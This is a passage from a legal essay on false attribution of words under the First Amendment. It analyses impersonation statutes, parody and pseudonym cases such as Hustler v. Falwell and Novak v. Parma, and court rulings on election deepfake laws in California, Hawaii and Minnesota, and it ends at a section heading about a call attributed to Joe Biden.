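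Wynn was right about the wording, but Chappell was poorly placed to make the argument. He had lied to a police officer to escape a fine, and he didn't claim that the First Amendment protected that lie. The majority left open whether someone who told a more innocent lie could win. The result depends heavily on the powers that come with a police badge, so it gives limited support to laws about private names.

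### A false Facebook page

In Texas, it is a felony to use another person's name or persona to create a web page without consent and with intent to "harm, defraud, intimidate, or threaten" anyone. Prosecutors accused Billy Mack Maddison of making a Facebook page in Felicia Colburn's name. The trial judge struck down the law, reasoning that nobody could tell whether a page was harmful without looking at what it said. Two of three judges on the Texas Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Ex Parte Billy Mack Maddison* (2017).

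The court reasoned that the crime lies in taking someone's identity with bad intent, which is conduct, and that any words involved are only a means to it. It added that even if the law restricts speech, it is neutral because it mentions no topic and favours no viewpoint. The court then applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law passed. Maddison had pointed out that Chevy Chase's impression of President Ford made Ford look clumsy, perhaps on purpose, but the court dismissed this example as too fanciful to matter.

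The judges also adopted another court's view that the law itself serves a First Amendment interest by preventing "false and compelled speech" by the person whose identity is taken. This comes closer than anything in *Alvarez* to the argument from a person's authority over her own word. American courts have long held that the government may not force people to say things, and the Texas judges treated false attribution by a private person as a related harm.

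In his dissent, Chief Justice Tom Gray tested the claim of neutrality with an example. He thought it would be legal in Texas to post a message supporting a candidate and make it look as if the candidate had posted it, but a crime to post a negative message in the same way. If so, whether the post is a crime depends on its content. His hardest case was a photo of a candidate with the caption "I vote for life", which could help or hurt the candidate depending on who received it.

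Other Texas judges have not followed him. The Texas Court of Appeals expressly declined to in *Ex Parte Joseph Boyd* (2018) and upheld the law again in *Ex Parte Dan Trevino* (2023), a case about a page created in a woman's name on AdultFriendFinder. But the state's highest criminal court has since struck down a law about misstating the source of election messages. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* reports that six of the nine judges treated that law as content-based.

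An older federal ruling went further against a broader Georgia law, which made it a crime to send data over a computer network using a name to "falsely identify" the sender. In *ACLU v. Miller* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia relied on *McIntyre* to hold that the law was probably content-based, and blocked its enforcement while the case went on. Preventing fraud was a good enough reason for a law, but this one didn't require intent to deceive, so it could have covered people who used false names online to protect their privacy or avoid harassment.

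| | What the law forbade | Intent required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen Valor Act** | Falsely claiming a military medal | Knowing that the claim is false | Struck down, 2012 |
| **Virginia** | Pretending to be a police officer | To deceive, as the court read it | Upheld, 2012 |
| **Texas** | Creating a web page in another person's name | To harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten | Upheld, 2017 |
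| **Georgia** | Using a name online to identify oneself falsely | None | Blocked, 1997 |

A law against every false signature treats all messages alike, but it also covers harmless ones, which was the main problem with Georgia's law. Requiring an intent to harm avoids this problem, but prosecutors will often have to prove that intent from what the message says, as Gray complained. His complaint isn't decisive, because after *City of Austin* a law isn't content-based merely because a court must read the message to apply it. The complaint is stronger when the only harm is that readers think less of the named person, since courts usually treat a law as content-based if its purpose is to prevent readers' reactions to a message.

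One solution would be to require that the impostor intended someone to take a significant step in the belief that the named person was speaking. That would cover a forged resignation and a forged endorsement, whether flattering or not, but probably not the thank-you email to the bridge crew. It might not cover the apology either, unless forgiving someone counts as a significant step.

The Texas judges' other reason, that impersonation is conduct, is now weaker. Colorado had forbidden therapists to try to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity, and the lower courts upheld the ban as a rule about professional conduct. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1 on 31 March 2026. The Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that it did so because the therapist who sued only talked to her clients and the law restricted what she could say according to viewpoint. The First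 Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar* notes that the majority still recognised exceptions for fraud and defamation. Impersonation laws rarely favour one viewpoint, so the decision doesn't by itself invalidate them. But when a defendant has only posted words, a state now has to defend the law on grounds other than that impersonation is conduct.

### Testimony and counterfeit evidence

Marc Blitz argues that *Alvarez* shouldn't govern every kind of falsehood. He distinguishes false testimony, in which a speaker asks others to take his word for something, from falsehoods that fake independent evidence, such as forged recordings and official documents. Because these forgeries corrupt the sources people would use to check a claim, he would give the government more room to regulate them.

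His example of the fake Defense Department register shows why the distinction matters. Kennedy protected Alvarez's lie partly because the public could check it against a register. Someone who forges the register undermines the remedy Kennedy relied on. A court could therefore allow a law against the forgery without weakening the protection for the lie.

Blitz distinguishes counterfeit evidence from testimony, which is different from distinguishing false sources from false content. An email from the mayor's hacked account and a clone of her voice both counterfeit evidence. But a blogger who writes under his own name that the mayor called the residents idiots is giving testimony about what she said, and readers can doubt him as they would doubt any other gossip. Someone who phones a resident and merely says "I'm the mayor" is also giving testimony, about himself. A faked photograph of a collapsed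 bridge counterfeits evidence without attributing words to anybody. Blitz gives a good reason for a special rule about forged evidence, which would cover many false attributions but leave out most invented quotations.

In *Liars* (2021), Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, proposes that the Constitution should protect false statements unless the government can show that they threaten serious harm that it can't avoid by means that restrict speech less. He would consider what the speaker knew and how severe, likely and imminent the harm is. Protection would range from none for a deliberate lie that is almost certain to cause a disaster in an hour to a great deal for an honest mistake with small and distant effects.

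Suppose a stranger sends residents a flood warning in the mayor's name, telling them to drive across a bridge he knows is unsafe. His message fails every part of Sunstein's test. The mayor's name makes people more likely to obey, and they may be on the bridge before she can correct the message. The forged thank-you email would almost certainly be protected, and so would the forged apology unless a court counted the mayor's loss of control over her own word as a serious harm. The test fits the ordinary-lie view because it treats a false source as something that makes harm more likely and harder to prevent, and a false statement that did the same without naming anyone would fail just as easily.

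The tests also differ in how well they fit existing law. Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* rejects any general weighing of the costs and benefits of speech, so Sunstein's approach is closer to Breyer's. Blitz asks courts to recognise a difference that the Court did not consider in *Alvarez*, which may be easier than asking them to abandon the reasoning in that case.

### The danger of a new category

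The main objection to treating false attribution as a separate kind of unprotected speech is that officials would abuse the category. They are quoted more often than anyone else and have influence over prosecutors. Suppose a city employee leaks a genuine email in which the mayor admits that she ignored warnings about a bridge. The mayor could call the email a forgery and ask the police to investigate. Even if a jury acquitted the employee, he would have spent months under suspicion, and the next employee with an embarrassing email might keep quiet. Breyer's worry about the pacifist applies here too, because a prosecutor could pursue forgeries that hurt the governing party and overlook those that help it.

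Supporters can reply that a ban on false attribution doesn't need the list of forbidden subjects that Kennedy feared. The government would judge only whether a particular person said or approved particular words, not what is true about bridges, vaccines or wars. The *Alvarez* dissenters similarly defended the Stolen Valor Act, which covered facts that were easy to prove and that the speaker knew at first hand. But that defence failed, and it isn't always easy to prove who said something. The courts in the *Eppler* case couldn't establish whether Eppler had made the remark about testing the economy, and a leaker may not be able to prove that an email is genuine without exposing his source.

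A better reply is to limit who can use the law and specify what they must prove. A legislature could leave most cases to civil suits by the named person, and require her to prove both that she never said the words and that the defendant knew it. The leaker would then win whenever the evidence was unclear. Criminal penalties could remain for impostors who seek money or official power, or who try to get their victims to take some other significant step. The federal court in Golb's case imposed a similar limit when it refused to let New York punish deception alone.

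Limits of this kind also make a new category less necessary. Fraud and defamation are already outside the First Amendment's protection, and a narrow law covering the remaining cases might survive strict scrutiny. But courts would still require a harm other than the false attribution itself. American free-speech law has no obvious place for a complaint based only on the fact that the mayor never apologised, except perhaps in the Texas judges' remark about compelled speech.

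### Words that no person wrote

Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment covers AI output. If it doesn't, *Alvarez* would do little to stop a state from forbidding chatbots to impersonate people. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the output is generally protected, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in creating their own speech. Peter Salib argued in 2024 that it isn't protected. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

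In *Speech Certainty*, published in the Stanford Law Review in 2025, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that something is a person's speech only if he knows what he is saying when he says it. The programmers of a machine-learning system can't know what it will produce, so on this view its output isn't their speech.

This theory matters less to impersonation when a person reads the program's words before sending them. A scammer who has a program write an email in the mayor's name, reads it and presses send knows what he is saying. The email is as much his speech as if he had typed it, and a law against it raises the same constitutional questions. The theory matters more when nobody reads the words first, as when a chatbot invents a quotation in answer to a question. The company couldn't then claim the output as its own speech, though the user might still claim a right to receive it. That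 right is weakest when the quotation is false, because a user who asked what the mayor said has no obvious interest in receiving words she didn't say.

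## Parody, pseudonyms and ghostwriting

A columnist who writes a politician's "secret diary", a campaigner who signs a leaflet "a concerned taxpayer" and an aide who drafts the mayor's speech all put words under a name that isn't their own. Usually nobody has a complaint, so a rule against false attribution has to allow most of this. To see whether it can, we need to know whether the audience is wrong about the source, whether the person named agreed, and who is responsible for the words.

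### Imitations that give themselves away

*Spy Notes* was a parody of the Cliffs Notes study guides, and its cover copied their yellow background and black stripes. A trial judge blocked its release because she thought buyers would be confused. An appeals court lifted the order, and Feinberg (1989) explained why in *Cliffs Notes, Inc. v. Bantam Doubleday Dell Publishing Group, Inc*. A parody has to convey two contradictory messages at once, "that it is the original, but also that it is not the original". A parody that conveys only the first message deceives people.

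Buyers had several ways to recognize *Spy Notes* as a parody. The front cover said "A Satire" five times, the price was more than double that of *Cliffs Notes*, and the book came with a device for generating 16,765,056 plots. Judge Feinberg accepted that a few people might still buy it by mistake, but thought free expression was worth that risk. He added that a parody doesn't need a disclaimer on its cover.

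In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused parodists special protection when they use someone else's trademark to brand their own goods. But it also explained why a successful parody seldom confuses anyone, in a passage quoted by the law firm Akerman: "Self-deprecation is one thing; self-mockery far less ordinary." When a company seems to ridicule itself, people infer that someone else is speaking.

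Readers can also draw the opposite inference and believe a quotation more readily because it is damning, as Justice Kennedy observed in *Masson*. Which inference they draw depends mostly on how plausible the admission is. A scholar might well confess to a "minor failing", and nothing in Raphael Golb's emails, which he later defended as satire, gave readers reason to doubt that Schiffman had done so.

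In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, published a mock interview with the minister Jerry Falwell. It imitated a series of Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked suggestively about their "first time" and turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. Under his name and photograph, the magazine had Falwell say that his first time had been with his mother, in an outhouse, while drunk. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously".

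A jury rejected Jerry Falwell's libel claim over *Hustler*'s parody interview because nobody could reasonably take it as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless the parody contains a false statement of fact published with actual malice. Falwell argued that this parody was too outrageous to protect, but the Court thought that an outrageousness test would let jurors penalize speech because they disliked it.

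The interview humiliated Falwell by putting invented words in his mouth, but it wasn't false attribution, because readers could tell that he hadn't said them. A milder interview, in which he admitted to a drink before sermons to steady his nerves, would have been much less offensive but much more likely to mislead people about what he had said.

### Imitations that don't

Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that looked like the official page of the police department in Parma, Ohio, with the same profile picture. Only the posts showed that it was fake. One offered free abortions in a police van, and another encouraged minorities not to apply for jobs. The page was up for twelve hours. Eleven people phoned the police about it, some to ask whether it was real. Officers arrested Novak under a law against using a computer to disrupt police work, and he spent four days in jail. A jury acquitted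 him, and he sued.

Thapar (2019), in *Novak v. Parma*, let much of the lawsuit go ahead. The officers had pointed to the confused callers, but he wrote that the legal test is what a reasonable reader would think, not what the "most gullible person on Facebook" would. A parodist also doesn't have to label his work. *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, doesn't announce that its headlines are false, although people sometimes believe them.

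Three years later, in *Anthony Novak v. City of Parma, Ohio*, the same judge ruled against Novak (Thapar, 2022). Thapar focused on two things Novak had done besides writing jokes. Novak had deleted comments that said the page was fake, and he had copied the department's public warning about the page onto it word for word, to "deepen his satire". Thapar thought it was a difficult question whether the First Amendment protected either act. Because the officers could reasonably have believed that it didn't, Novak couldn't sue them. Thapar still doubted that the page had been worth prosecuting.

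The copied warning contains no joke, so someone who saw only that post would have thought the police had written it. A reader who had just seen the post about the abortion van would have realized that Novak was teasing the police. It is fairer to judge the whole page, since that is what visitors saw. Deleting the comments is harder to defend. A comedian needn't explain his joke, but those comments corrected other readers' mistakes, and deleting them made the mistakes last longer.

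Courts also disagree about how quickly readers must be able to see that an imitation is a joke. In *PETA v. Doughney* (2001), the Fourth Circuit held that a website called "People Eating Tasty Animals" at peta.org wasn't a parody of the animal rights group PETA, because the address alone suggested the real group and the joke appeared only once the page had loaded. Landry (2007) argues that the court misinterpreted the *Cliffs Notes* test. Feinberg's opinion supports him, because Feinberg counted clues that a puzzled buyer would find by opening the book.

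A parody in London's *Evening Standard* misled people even though the newspaper named its real author. In 1997 the *Evening Standard* began a weekly column headed "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", next to a photograph of Clark, a Conservative politician who had published well-known diaries. Under the heading, the newspaper explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining what Clark might have written. Clark sued for false attribution and for *passing off*, the English wrong of misrepresenting one's goods as someone else's.

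Clark won on both grounds. According to O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law report*, Mr Justice Lightman asked whether a substantial number of readers had been misled, more than momentarily, into thinking that Clark was the author. He concluded that they had, because the line about Bradshaw didn't undo the effect of the heading and the photograph. The Independent quotes him as saying it was no defence that more "literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent" readers would have noticed. The newspaper that ran the parodies could go on printing them if it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough.

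The columns were ludicrous, but that made it less obvious that they were parody than it had with Falwell. Clark was a self-confessed philanderer who published his diaries, so a reader could think an entry absurd and still believe he had written it. Elton John, by contrast, lost a libel case over a spoof diary in *The Guardian* which suggested that his annual charity party used up much of the money it was supposed to raise. Out-Law, a legal news site, reported the High Court's view that readers wouldn't take this literally. Unlike Clark's claim, which depended on whether readers believed he had written the columns, John's depended on whether they believed what the diary said.

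Lightman's standard protects careless readers, which Thapar's mostly doesn't do. The English approach also gives the named person more protection. It is easier to accept because the *Standard* had to change how it presented the column and pay Clark's costs, whereas Novak went to jail.

Even an obvious satire can contain a part that misleads. A German magazine's photomontage showed Deutsche Telekom's chairman sitting on a huge, crumbling letter T, with his head on another man's body. Nobody could have mistaken it for a real scene, but the magazine had also stretched his face by about 5%, which he said made his cheeks fleshier and his skin paler. The Federal Court of Justice treated the whole picture as satire. The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed in *1 BvR 240/04* (2005), reasoning that readers can't treat a change as part of the joke if they can't see it, and that it didn't matter whether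 the change flattered him. It sent the case back, partly because nobody had established whether the changes were large enough to matter.

The case was about a face, but its reasoning also applies to words. Suppose a magazine prints a spoof interview with the mayor in which nine answers are absurd and the tenth is a dull, believable remark about tolls. Readers who laugh at the nine may assume that she really said the tenth.

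Copying can turn a harmless parody into a false attribution. *Hustler* also listed the Falwell interview as fiction on its contents page, which a photocopy of the interview would leave out. A screenshot showing only the text of Novak's recruitment post and the department's picture could have passed for evidence of racism in a real police force. Anyone who knowingly circulated it as genuine would have falsely attributed the post to the police, which Novak had not done. Novak would have been to blame only if he had wanted that to happen. Because people share posts one at a time, it is considerate to put a clue in each of them, but a legal duty to do so would end deadpan humour.

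### Names withheld and names borrowed

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Ohio. She put her name on some of them and signed the rest "concerned parents and taxpayers". State law required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it, and the elections commission fined her $100. A local court reversed the fine, partly because she hadn't misled anyone, but Ohio's higher courts restored it. The US Supreme Court ruled in her favour after her death, in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995).

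Scalia (1995), dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, objected that every state except California had some law of this kind. Thomas (1995), concurring in the same case, concluded that freedom of speech and of the press, as Americans originally understood it, included anonymous political leaflets. The fight over ratification provides good evidence for this. John Jay, the victim of the "arrant forgery" Madison complained about, was himself writing under a false name. He, Madison and Alexander Hamilton signed their essays for the Constitution "Publius", after a Roman statesman.

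Readers knew that "Publius" was a pseudonym, and could give his arguments as much weight as they thought an unnamed writer deserved. Readers of the forged letter were mistaken about who was speaking. This difference matters for both of the philosophers' main arguments. An unsigned leaflet doesn't present any particular person as vouching for it, so nobody relies on an assurance that a real person never gave. Its author also doesn't make a decision that belonged to someone else. Readers do lose the chance to hold a known person responsible, but they can see that they have lost it. A writer who keeps the same pseudonym restores some of that accountability, because readers can compare what Publius says this week with what he said last week.

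A pseudonym becomes deceptive when it leads readers to believe something false that matters to them. The signature "Concerned parents and taxpayers" would have slightly exaggerated McIntyre's support if she had been the only one. The Facebook pages that Norton describes, in which invented Black men urged Black voters to boycott an election, were much worse, because the speakers' apparent identity led readers to give the advice more weight. When one writer uses ten pseudonyms to agree with himself, readers overestimate how many people hold the view.

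### Making someone else's words your own

Suppose the mayor's aide writes, "I am grateful to the crew who worked through the night," and the mayor reads it and tells him to send it. The residents get the same sentence that the stranger sent them, and the mayor didn't type it in either case. But this time she has decided to say it and will answer for it, and residents rely on that when they see her name. Because she approved the message, she also has no complaint of her own.

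The residents may still be wrong about who chose the words. That rarely matters with politicians, since everyone knows they employ speechwriters. It matters when the reader is judging the writer's ability or effort, as with an exam essay or a love poem. A student who hands in an essay he bought has authorised every word of it. He is cheating by lying about his own achievement, but he hasn't falsely attributed the essay to anyone.

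People sometimes adopt a text without reading it. In 1991 the basketball player Charles Barkley complained that his own autobiography had misquoted him. He had written it with a journalist and hadn't read it before publication. Readers could still fairly hold him to it, because he had put his name on the book and could have checked it. Courts generally hold people to contracts they signed without reading for much the same reason.

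A person can be responsible for words without having meant them. Suppose a student drafts her own recommendation and her professor signs it without reading it. The university that receives it thinks he has judged her work excellent, when he has made no such judgement. The student hasn't forged anything, since he agreed to sign. The professor is at fault for misleading the university by lending his name to an opinion he doesn't hold, whereas the person named in a forgery may be a victim.

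How much attention someone must give to words before adopting them as their own depends on what the words do. If the mayor tells her aide to let residents know whenever the bridge reopens, she has decided what he may say and needn't see each notice. An apology requires more, because she can hardly apologise for something she hasn't considered. The same applies to drafts written by AI. If she asks a chatbot for a polite reply to a resident with a damaged car and sends it unread, she has to answer for any promise in it that the city will pay for repairs, though she never decided to make one. A human aide would probably have asked her before promising that.

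### A test and a hard case

These cases suggest a test. Someone has falsely attributed words to another person if both of the following are true.

1. A substantial share of the audience, giving the message the attention that such messages usually get, would take the words to be that person's, and for long enough to matter.
2. That person hasn't adopted the words, either by approving what they say or by authorising someone to say that sort of thing for her.

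| | Would the audience take the words to be the named person's? | Had that person adopted them? | Who should answer for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falwell's mock interview** | No | No | *Hustler* |
| **Novak's page, seen whole** | Probably not | No | Novak |
| **Clark's "secret diary"** | Yes | No | The *Evening Standard* |
| **McIntyre's unsigned leaflets** | No one is named | Does not apply | McIntyre, if anyone could identify her |
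| **A speech the mayor approved** | Yes | Yes | The mayor |
| **A recommendation signed unread** | Yes | Only barely | The professor |

Of these six, only Clark's column clearly counts as false attribution. The test is closer to Lightman's approach than to Thapar's, because it depends on how people actually read. That makes it a reasonable guide to who has been wronged but a risky basis for criminal law, since a writer can't always predict how carelessly people will read him.

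The hardest case for parody is a hoax whose author wants people to believe it for an hour or two. On 3 December 2004, the twentieth anniversary of a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people, BBC World interviewed a man it believed was a spokesman for Dow Chemical. Dow had since bought Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant. The man announced that Dow accepted full responsibility and would spend $12 billion on compensation and other help. He was one of the Yes Men, a pair of activists who impersonate companies they oppose, and Dow had to say publicly that it had no such plan.

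The hoax was plainly false attribution under the test, because viewers had no reason to doubt the man and Dow had authorised nothing he said. Yet many people who would condemn Golb admire the Yes Men. Rini and Cohen would count Dow's denial as a harm, but the hoax was meant to force that denial, so that Dow would have to say publicly what it was refusing to do.

It is better to admit that the hoax was a false attribution and argue about whether it was justified, as people do with other lies told for a good cause. An exception for hoaxes that are quickly revealed would be risky, because a fraudster can do a lot of damage in two hours. An exception for hoaxes aimed at powerful companies would be too broad, because almost everyone who impersonates a company thinks badly of it or wants its money. Dow's own complaint is fairly weak, since it could correct the record the same day before a worldwide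 audience. The survivors in Bhopal who believed the news have a much stronger one.

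## Forged statements by election candidates

Dow could correct the Yes Men's announcement the same day, with no vote approaching. A candidate may have less time to correct a forged statement before people vote. In 1972 Donald Segretti, who was working for President Nixon's re-election, mailed a letter on "Citizens for Muskie" stationery, as though it came from Edmund Muskie's campaign for the Democratic nomination. It accused two of Muskie's rivals, Senators Humphrey and Jackson, of sexual misconduct. According to Green, Segretti later testified that he hadn't wanted anyone to believe the accusations, only to create confusion among the candidates. The letter could create that confusion only if readers believed it came from Muskie's campaign.

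Prosecutors charged him under a federal ban on campaign literature that didn't name the person responsible for it. The ban was a poor fit because the letter did name someone. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a law aimed more directly at this kind of forgery. More than half of the states now have laws on deepfakes in elections, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen that The Washington Times (2026) reported.

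### Green's narrow ban

Green defines counterfeit campaign speech as material faked to look as if it comes from a candidate, in order to confuse voters and distort the election. It can be a video, a leaflet or a post from a pirated Twitter account. Her definition excludes false claims about a candidate and convincing fakes of other things, such as a riot that never happened or the candidate's car outside a motel. She covers only candidates because American law already restricts some speech to protect elections, for example near polling places.

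Her proposed law would make it a crime to knowingly create fake material depicting an identifiable candidate, with intent to deceive voters and distort the election process, if it is published within a set number of days before an election. Parodies and clearly labelled fakes would be exempt. A court would have to decide only whether the material was fake and what its maker intended.

Green thinks such fakes harm voters most directly. A voter who supports a candidate because of a forged speech may help elect someone who holds the opposite views. To protect herself, she would have to authenticate every recording of every candidate, including the real ones, and Green fears that many people would stop paying attention instead.

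She compares the harm to elections with the reasons for campaign finance disclosure. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court let corporations spend freely on their own campaign speech, but voted 8–1 to uphold rules requiring them to disclose that spending. If voters are entitled to know who paid for an advertisement, they have at least as good a reason to know whether the candidate in it is really speaking. But the comparison supports a labelling rule better than a ban, because disclosure adds information without removing the advertisement.

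A forged statement can lose a candidate both votes and dignity. Green's argument about votes relies on a 2006 study by the political scientist John Bullock. Participants read about a Senate candidate's positions and still thought less of the candidate after learning that the researchers had invented them. Green concludes that a denial can't undo a forgery. But the participants had read descriptions of the candidate's views, not forged speeches, so the study shows that corrections work poorly against false content too. It doesn't show that false attribution does more lasting damage than false content, and Barari and colleagues found that fake video was no more convincing than the same scandal in text.

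Green's argument about dignity is stronger. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article founded American privacy law, thought the public could fairly discuss a candidate's speech impediment. Green replies that this doesn't entitle anyone to invent one for a candidate.

That example also shows that Green's category is wider than false attribution. It would include the 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had slowed down to make her sound drunk, even though she had said every word in it.

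Green has practical doubts about her own proposal. Experts may need a long time to expose a good fake, and its maker may be anonymous or live abroad. A forgery released on the eve of an election will have done its damage before any court can act. She considers requiring platforms to remove reported fakes for a short period before the vote, as they do with material that infringes copyright, but recognises that campaigns could use this to get their opponents' genuine speech removed. She still thinks stiff penalties and well-publicised prosecutions would deter some people, even if they came after the election.

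### Whom does a forger misrepresent?

The table compares the post-Watergate federal law with a Texas law from 1987 and a deepfake law that Minnesota passed in 2023.

| | What it forbids | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **52 U.S.C. 30124** (federal) | A candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, may not "fraudulently misrepresent himself", or a group he controls, as acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them | A campaign that writes on its rival's letterhead | Most forgeries by outsiders, flattering forgeries and perhaps deepfakes |
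| **Texas Election Code 255.004(b)** | Knowingly representing that a campaign message "emanates from a source other than its true source", to injure a candidate or influence the result | Forged letters and texts, and probably forged videos, whoever makes them | Invented quotations that a writer reports under his own name |
| **Minnesota Statutes 609.771** | Spreading a deepfake near an election without the consent of the person shown, to injure a candidate or influence the result | Realistic fake recordings and pictures, including flattering ones | Forged letters |

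The federal wording fits Segretti's letter, because he was pretending to write for Muskie's campaign. A rival's aide might instead clone a senator's voice and post the recording on his own account, presenting himself as an ordinary user who had found it. He would be misrepresenting the senator, but the statute forbids him only to misrepresent *himself* or a group he controls. If he made the clip look like an official release from her campaign, he would also be misrepresenting himself, and the statute might then apply.

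In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which handles civil enforcement of the statute, concluded that the statute applies whatever technology someone uses, including AI. That conclusion doesn't settle whom the aide has misrepresented. A similar Alabama law applies to "any person", so it also covers outsiders, but it keeps the wording about misrepresenting oneself.

The Texas provision comes closest to a law about the source alone, since it applies whether or not the rest of the message is true. But it covers much more than forgery. A leaflet signed "Publius" arguably claims a source other than its true one, and almost everybody who writes a campaign leaflet hopes to influence the result. Texas's highest criminal court struck down the law, treating it as content-based.

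Minnesota's law defines a deepfake as material that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do, and that is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. A fake of a candidate silently taking a bribe would count, although it attributes no words to her.

### California and Hawaii

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a computer-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was a parody.

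California's AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered recordings that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Among other things, it forbade fakes that showed candidates saying or doing things they hadn't, if this was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It allowed parody only with a label. Anyone who received a forbidden recording could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff.

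Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he found that the law singled out speech on certain topics and favoured one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Chief Judge Gray had made much the same complaint about how Texas's online impersonation law would work in practice, whereas California had written the distinction into the text of its law.

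The state compared its law with those against fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie or suffer an injury, while California's law required only a likelihood of harm. He thought the state could have relied on existing laws, funded education about AI or encouraged fact-checking. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an outside group supporting California, suggested comparing the law with those on impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

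He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her. The state's lawyer wouldn't say whether the law covered the Harris video. The law also required a parody label so large that it would often fill the screen, which Mendez said "would kill the joke". His order bars California from enforcing the law against the named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else.

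A companion law, AB 2655, would have made social media platforms remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. The same judge struck it down on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*. Legal Newsline noted that the judge did not decide the free-speech arguments and that the ruling applied to only two platforms.

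Hawaii tried to avoid some of these problems. Its Act 191 covered fakes that could affect voters in either direction, and it applied only if the person distributing a fake was reckless about that risk. A court still ruled against the law in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), three days before it was due to come back into effect for that year's elections. The second plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels".

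The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the Act singled out speech about candidates and ballot questions, and treated broadcasters better than ordinary speakers. It also thought enforcement would be one-sided, because candidates would not sue over fakes that helped them. The experts disagreed about whether corrections can catch up with deepfakes, and the plaintiffs' expert pointed out that written misinformation also spreads quickly and stays in people's minds. Both sides' experts agreed that teaching people to judge political media would help, though the state had reservations, mainly about the cost. The state had also conceded that existing defamation law would cover much of what the Act prohibited.

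Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred enforcement of the Act, a decision that Calvert (2026) welcomed in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* as a victory for satire.

### Minnesota's law survives for now

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. They lost the first round without a ruling on whether the law is constitutional. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Colloton (2026) found that Kohls had nothing to fear from the law, because a reasonable person wouldn't take a video labelled as parody for real speech. Franson could sue, since her copy had no label and there was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had found the video realistic. But Franson, who had voted for the law, waited more than sixteen months before asking for an emergency order, so the court refused it.

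The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, objected that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title and not in the video itself, while the statute depends only on how realistic the video is. Posting the same recording on Franson's channel may have been a crime because the title that labelled it a parody on Kohls's channel wasn't copied with it.

The appeals court left the trial judge free to decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional, and the plaintiffs' lawyers list the suit as open (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024). X has challenged the law in a separate suit but has lost the chance to argue that Section 230 overrides it. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge in that suit found no evidence that X spreads deepfakes to influence elections. The law remains in force,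 though no court has upheld it.

### Could a source-only law survive?

Platform immunity explains only why AB 2655 failed. A rule about false sources that gave platforms the same duty would have conflicted with the same federal law. Parody mattered mostly because parodists brought the lawsuits and their videos showed how much the laws covered. California's labeling requirement was a separate constitutional defect, but removing it would have left a complete ban on the same videos, which would have been worse.

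The main problem with the California and Hawaii laws was that they punished falsehoods about a political subject without requiring anyone to suffer a recognised harm. States have rarely been able to do that since *Alvarez*.

A law could instead forbid people to present words as a candidate's own when they know she didn't say or authorise them and intend voters to believe she did. This would fix several of the faults. The law would cover flattering forgeries as well as damaging ones, and nobody would have to predict how a video might affect the vote. An obvious parody would need no label, because its author doesn't intend anyone to believe it.

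However, the law would still apply only to speech attributed to candidates, so a court would probably treat it as content-based. If the state extended it to everyone, it would also cover harmless false signatures, which was much of the problem with Georgia's law. Mendez also rejected the idea that an intent to deceive voters is enough by itself, and Green's ban depends on such an intent. What happened to the Texas provision is the most direct evidence, though a better-drafted law would at least not cover pseudonyms.

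Green's best answer is that correction works badly against a forged recording, because voters also have to authenticate the recording of the candidate's denial. Neither judge addressed this point when weighing counter-speech. It might persuade another court, but I don't think that is likely for a law that requires no harm beyond the deception.

A narrower law has better prospects. Mendez suggested that California could punish false statements about when and where to vote, or false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. A state could follow that suggestion by making it a crime to forge a candidate's words in order to keep people from voting.

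### The call from "Joe Biden"

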